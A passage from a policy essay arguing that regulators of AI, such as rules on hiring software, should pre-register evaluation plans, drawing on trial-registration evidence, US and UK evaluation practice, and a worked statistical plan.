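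A list of indicators, like the one in the Commission's 2021 monitoring plan for the AI Act, lets the regulator decide later which indicator matters and how far it has to move for the rule to count as a success. A fixed plan also protects the analyst. If a minister dislikes a result and asks for a different method, the analyst can point out that the department chose the method before it knew the result.

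### Ten chances to find a success

Suppose a rule on hiring software has no effect at all, and the regulator measures ten outcomes, such as complaints, lawsuits and the share of women invited to interviews. If each test has a 5 percent chance of showing an improvement that isn't real, and the outcomes are independent of one another, the chance of at least one apparent success is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

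A useless rule therefore has a 40 percent chance of appearing to improve at least one of the ten outcomes. The regulator could report that outcome truthfully, and readers who never heard about the other nine would find it convincing. A government that wants to repeal the rule has the same ten chances to find evidence of harm.

Related outcomes tend to move together, which lowers the figure. But regulators can choose among start dates, comparison groups and ways of counting, which raises it. AI rules offer more of these choices than most rules do, because "incident" can be defined in many ways.

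Naming one main outcome in advance brings the chance of a false success back to 5 percent. A regulator that wants to keep all ten outcomes can instead require stronger evidence for each. If every test has only a 0.5 percent chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5 percent. However, this stricter standard makes real improvements harder to detect.

### Evidence from medicine, psychology and behavioural trials

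The most striking figures come from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had declared their outcomes in a public registry before publication for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

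Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to make one of these the main outcome afterward, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

This before-and-after comparison has the same weaknesses as those in studies of regulation. Ordinary care for heart patients was improving, which makes it harder for any added treatment to show a benefit. The institute had also become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one rival explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with effective old ones instead of placebos, but they do not claim that registration caused the change.

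Their list of trials gives another reason for caution, because 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year the registry opened, so many of them probably registered after they had started. Very large trials also often show no significant benefit. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the research plan and decides whether to publish before anyone has results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles from the same period in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary articles.

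General changes over time are a smaller concern here, but researchers choose which format to use, and they may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt or for repeating earlier work that others doubt. The format also combines a fixed plan with guaranteed publication, so we can't tell from the gap how much each contributes. Scheel and colleagues think reduced bias is a plausible part of the explanation.

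The third comparison is the closest to government. Nudge units are teams that test small changes in how public bodies deal with people, such as rewording a reminder letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' complete records.

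DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse. In a small trial, only a large estimate is statistically significant, so a journal that selects for significant results will mostly print estimates that are too high. Most of the rest arose because the two groups tested different kinds of nudge.

This is strong evidence for promising to publish everything, but weaker evidence for fixing the analysis in advance, because the comparison did not isolate that step. Publishing everything may also improve forecasts. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' results, most forecasts were too high, but those of people who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right. Perhaps they had learned from seeing the failures too, a chance that people who write impact assessments rarely get.

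None of the three studies looked at reviews of regulation. A fixed plan might help more there, because reviewers without a control group have more choices to make, or less, because a regulator can commit in advance to a poor comparison.

### Departures from the plan

Researchers often don't follow the plans they register. The psychologist Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a journal's badge for pre-registration. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every change, and nine disclosed none.

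Some plans are so vague that no later choice could violate them. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025), a guideline for writing medical trial plans, notes that many of these plans leave out key parts of the design. A regulator that promised only to "assess effects on applicants" could later choose any of the ten outcomes without breaking its promise.

But a change of plan can be justified. In the Health-Led Trials, which tested employment support for people with health problems in Britain, evaluators published their plan before the service began and amended it several times, describing each change so readers could judge the reasons. Blumenau and colleagues want reports to describe every departure and to include results from an analysis as close as possible to the original plan, even if the headline figure comes from another method. Readers can then see whether the change altered the conclusion.

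### Evaluation plans in the United States

The closest American equivalent comes from the Evidence Act of 2018, which requires 24 large federal agencies to publish the questions they want to answer about their programmes, policies and regulations, and how they plan to answer them. Under OMB's *Section 290—Evaluation and Evidence-Building Activities* (2025), each agency puts these into a single annual evidence plan, starting with fiscal year 2027. The plan covers three to five questions and lists the data, methods and timing for each. OMB also recommends that agencies publish the design and methods of an evaluation before it begins.

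These plans fall well short of pre-registration. OMB does not require them to include a threshold for success or failure, and some agencies may publish them before settling their criteria. In its *FY 2026 Annual Evaluation Plan* (2026), OPM, the federal personnel office, scheduled drafting the criteria as the first step of one evaluation.

An agency that issues dozens of rules can also cover only a few of them with five questions. The work on each question must take 12 months or less, although an agency may address one part of a larger question. Twelve months is too short to judge most rules, since the EU's guidelines advise waiting for about three years of data.

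OMB must approve the questions, and each must match a priority of the administration or the agency's head, so a question that might embarrass either has little chance of approval. Independent regulatory agencies do not have to take part, though OMB encourages them to. According to the Data Foundation's *Learning Agenda, Evidence Plans & Annual Evaluation Plans*, agencies need to consult the public only the first time they set their questions in a presidential term.

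Many agencies are not meeting even these requirements. When Ma (2026) checked the 24 agencies in late October for *State of the Evidence Act in 2026*, ten had a current plan, and 12 of the 72 senior posts that the law created were vacant. OMB had told agencies to publish their 2027 plans in February 2026, but the *Environmental Protection Agency Draft Fiscal Year 2027 Evidence Plan* (2026) was still open for comment at the end of April.

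Staff cuts make recovery harder. Hart (2026), in *The Federal Evidence Workforce Since the Evidence Act Became Law*, found that employment in occupations relevant to building and using evidence fell 16.6 percent between January 2025 and August 2026, compared with 12.1 percent across the government. The category covers 97 occupations, and the official data do not identify programme evaluators separately. In *The System for Using Evidence to Improve Federal Programs Has Been Gutted* (2026), a former head of the office that evaluated federal anti-poverty programmes argues that agencies have lost much of what they built over 30 years.

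One surviving unit comes close to full pre-registration. It is the evaluation office of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. The office writes an analysis plan for every project, and colleagues outside the project review it. Later, an analyst who has not worked on the project repeats the analysis using only the plan and the raw data. The office publishes its findings whether they are good, bad or show no effect.

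But GSA's *Capacity Assessment for Evaluation and Evidence Building* (2025) reports that, of the 21 evaluations of its own programmes that the office finished between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, only four examined outcomes or impact and 13 were descriptive. Managers worried that the procedure would produce answers too late to use, and one said that some colleagues were reluctant to work with the office because they feared its judgement.

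### Britain's registry

British government departments must register their evaluations on a public website, the Evaluation Registry, which held more than 2,000 evaluations by June 2026. The Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, runs the site. A parliamentary committee had recommended a tracking system, according to the task force's *The Evaluation Registry* (2025). The task force's *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry* requires a department to create an entry before it first collects data, so outsiders can see that a study existed even if the department never publishes it.

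The registry does much less to stop a department from changing its measure of success. According to the *Evaluation Registry FAQs*, an entry needs a title, the type of evaluation, its methods and a planned publication date, but not an outcome or threshold. Departments do not have to upload a plan, and they can edit an entry whenever they need to.

It also leaves out much of regulation. It excludes impact assessments, and it covers post-implementation reviews only if they use one of the evaluation methods in the government's handbook. Many regulators are exempt because they are agencies or other public bodies outside the central departments. Departments can also withhold plans that freedom-of-information law would let them keep secret, including some about policymaking.

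Blumenau and colleagues think full public registration may ask too much of government. Policies change during a study, the paperwork may not be worth it for a small one, and some details are sensitive for commercial or security reasons. As a compromise, they suggest that the department email a dated copy of its plan to the Evaluation Task Force. This would establish when the department wrote the plan, but the public could not compare the plan with the results unless someone released it.

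Requiring evaluation does not guarantee a good plan for it. The government's largest projects, such as railways and hospitals, must all be evaluated, but a 2025 review found that only 34 percent had a good-quality evaluation plan, according to the Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026). That was up from 8 percent in 2019, but projects costing £456 billion still lacked a good-quality plan.

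### Expiry dates and staggered starts

A sunset clause goes further than a review clause, because the rule expires on a set date unless the government renews it. This gives officials a strong reason to finish the review on time, whereas British departments now lose little when they miss a deadline.

But if British departments kept missing most of their deadlines, automatic expiry could abolish many rules that nobody had judged, including good ones. Companies might also delay spending on compliance if they expected a rule to lapse. And since neither kind of clause sets criteria for judging the rule, a government can renew or drop it for any reason. Attaching a registered plan to the clause would fix the criteria as well as the date.

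A staggered start can provide the comparison group that AI rules usually lack. The regulator holds a lottery among similar companies, applies the rule first to those drawn, and compares the two groups before the rest have to comply. The researchers in Gujarat similarly assigned factories at random to the new system of pollution audits.

A staggered start without a lottery may be no use for this purpose. The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to hiring software eight months before they apply to AI in toys, but comparing the two in the meantime would reveal almost nothing about the rules. Where a lottery is politically impossible, a regulator could apply a rule first to companies above a certain size and compare those just above the threshold with those just below it.

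### A worked plan

Suppose a city decides to require employers to post yearly bias audits of their hiring software, as New York did. It first identifies 400 employers that use such software, so that it is clear whom the rule covers. It then chooses 200 of them by lottery to start a year before the rest. The city publishes this plan before the lottery.

| Part of the plan | The city's commitment |
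|---|---|
| Main outcome | Whether the employer's website has a bias audit less than a year old |
| Data source | Investigators check all 400 websites at the end of the year, without knowing which employers have the duty |
| Comparison group | The 200 employers whose duty starts a year later |
| Analysis | The difference between the shares posting an audit, with a 95 percent confidence interval, keeping every employer in its original group |
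| Success | A difference of at least 5 percentage points, with an interval entirely above zero |
| Failure | An interval entirely below 5 points |
| Date | A report three months after the check |
| Analyst | A university team that the city's auditor chooses |
| Publication | Results, data and code, whatever the finding |

If 5 percent of employers post an audit without the duty and 15 percent with it, the investigators should find about 10 audits in one group and 30 in the other. Some difference would arise by chance. If the duty did nothing and 10 percent of both groups posted, the standard error of the difference would be

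√(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) = 0.03

The difference therefore has to exceed about 1.96 × 0.03, or 5.9 percentage points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the true effect is 10 points, the measured difference would exceed that threshold about 90 percent of the time. With 50 employers in each group instead of 200, the chance would drop below 40 percent, and the city would probably fail to detect the effect of a duty that had tripled the rate of posting.

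The plan can also show that the duty failed. If the duty had no effect and 5 percent of each group posted, the result would count as a failure about 60 percent of the time and as a success only 1 or 2 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the city would have to admit that it didn't know whether the duty worked.

Employers in the second group could weaken the comparison by preparing before the duty applies to them. If 10 percent of them posted an audit early, the true difference would shrink to 5 points and the chance of detecting it would fall to about a third. The plan should therefore have the investigators ask these employers, after the check, whether they had begun to prepare.

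A success here would show that the duty makes employers post audits, but not that the software discriminates less. An employer can post an audit showing that its software selects women at half the rate of men, and then change nothing. The employers with the worst results may also be among the 85 percent who still post nothing.

To measure discrimination, the city would need records of who applied and whom the software selected. Suppose the software selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of equally qualified women, and the duty narrows the gap from 10 points to 8. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this change, the city would need records of about 71,000 applicants, or nearly 180 per employer, spread evenly between men and women and between the two groups of employers. It would need more if applicants to the same employer tend to get similar treatment. Collecting this many records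 is feasible only if the law makes employers hand them over.

### When the technology changes

AI companies replace their products so quickly that a plan could be out of date before the study ends. Choosing outcomes that don't depend on a particular product partly solves this problem. For example, the share of qualified applicants whom software rejects remains a useful measure after a new model arrives, whereas one model's score on a test may not.

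A plan can also include "what if" statements, as Blumenau and colleagues describe them. For example, the city could state in advance that if more than a fifth of employers stopped using hiring software, it would report how many had stopped as a separate result and still count them in the main one.

The regulator can publish dated amendments for changes nobody foresaw. The Innovation Growth Lab's *IGL Trial Protocol Template* (2026) has space for a plan's date and version and for a record of changes to the design. One entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public register of economics experiments, shows that researchers raised their planned number of participants from 1,036 to 1,140 in April 2026, and it displays the old and new text side by side. Readers have little reason to distrust an amendment made before the analyst has seen the outcomes, but they should give more weight to the original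 analysis if the amendment came afterward.

Fast change is also a reason to have a comparison group. When developers release better hiring software halfway through the year, employers in both groups can get it, so the improvement largely cancels out. Amendments still can't fix every study. If the two groups end up using completely different software, the regulator may have to report that the test failed.

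### The cost of making people wait

A staggered start leaves some people without protection for a time, and how much this matters depends on the rule. On the regulator's first estimates for the invented rule on testing hiring software, each company's test costs €4,000 a year and protects applicants from losses of €5,000. Starting a year late at 200 companies would therefore cost applicants €1 million and save the companies €800,000, a net loss of €200,000. If the comparison showed that the rule actually loses €10 million a year, as it did under less favourable assumptions, and the government therefore dropped it a year sooner, the saving would be 50 times the loss from the delay.

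The applicants who went unprotected would still have reason to complain, since they bear the loss and others get most of the benefit. Their complaint is weaker when the regulator has too few inspectors to cover every company in the first year, because some companies will then go uninspected anyway and the lottery only determines which ones.

When a rule is meant to prevent deaths or catastrophes, withholding its protection from some people to test it would usually be wrong. The regulator could apply the rule to everyone at once and randomise something less important, such as which companies get detailed guidance or an early inspection. It would learn how to enforce the rule better, but not whether the rule works. It could also register a before-and-after comparison. This is weaker evidence, but registering it prevents officials from choosing the dates afterwards.

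### Easy targets

A regulator that writes its own test can make it easy to pass. The Evaluation Task Force set itself a target of advising on programmes worth £80 billion, and says it had advised on programmes worth £554 billion by March 2025 (Evaluation Task Force, 2025). Either the unit did far better than expected or the target was too low, and the two figures don't show which. The target also measured the advice given, not whether programmes improved.

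The impact assessment helps prevent this, because it records the promises that persuaded people to accept the rule. If preventing a wrongful rejection is worth €5,000, the hiring-software rule has to prevent 8,000 a year to cover its cost of €40 million. A regulator that set its threshold at 2,000 could announce a success while the rule lost €30 million a year. Somebody outside the department should therefore approve the plan before the rule takes effect, and refuse any threshold below the break-even point. The plan could also commit the regulator to reporting how the result compares with its original forecast of 10,000.

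A review board would be better placed to approve the plan than GSA's evaluators or OMB, since it already examines the impact assessment. GSA's evaluators review one another's plans, which catches mistakes, but they all work for the agency whose programmes they study. OMB is outside the agencies but answers to the president. In Britain, departments would have a reason to write an adequate plan if the Regulatory Policy Committee required one for a green rating.

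Boards also depend on governments, and a friendly board could approve an easy test. Publishing the draft plan for comment would help, because both companies and the people the rule protects could object to the outcome or the threshold. Before the results are known, neither side can be sure which choice will favour it, so both have more reason to agree on a fair test than they will afterwards.
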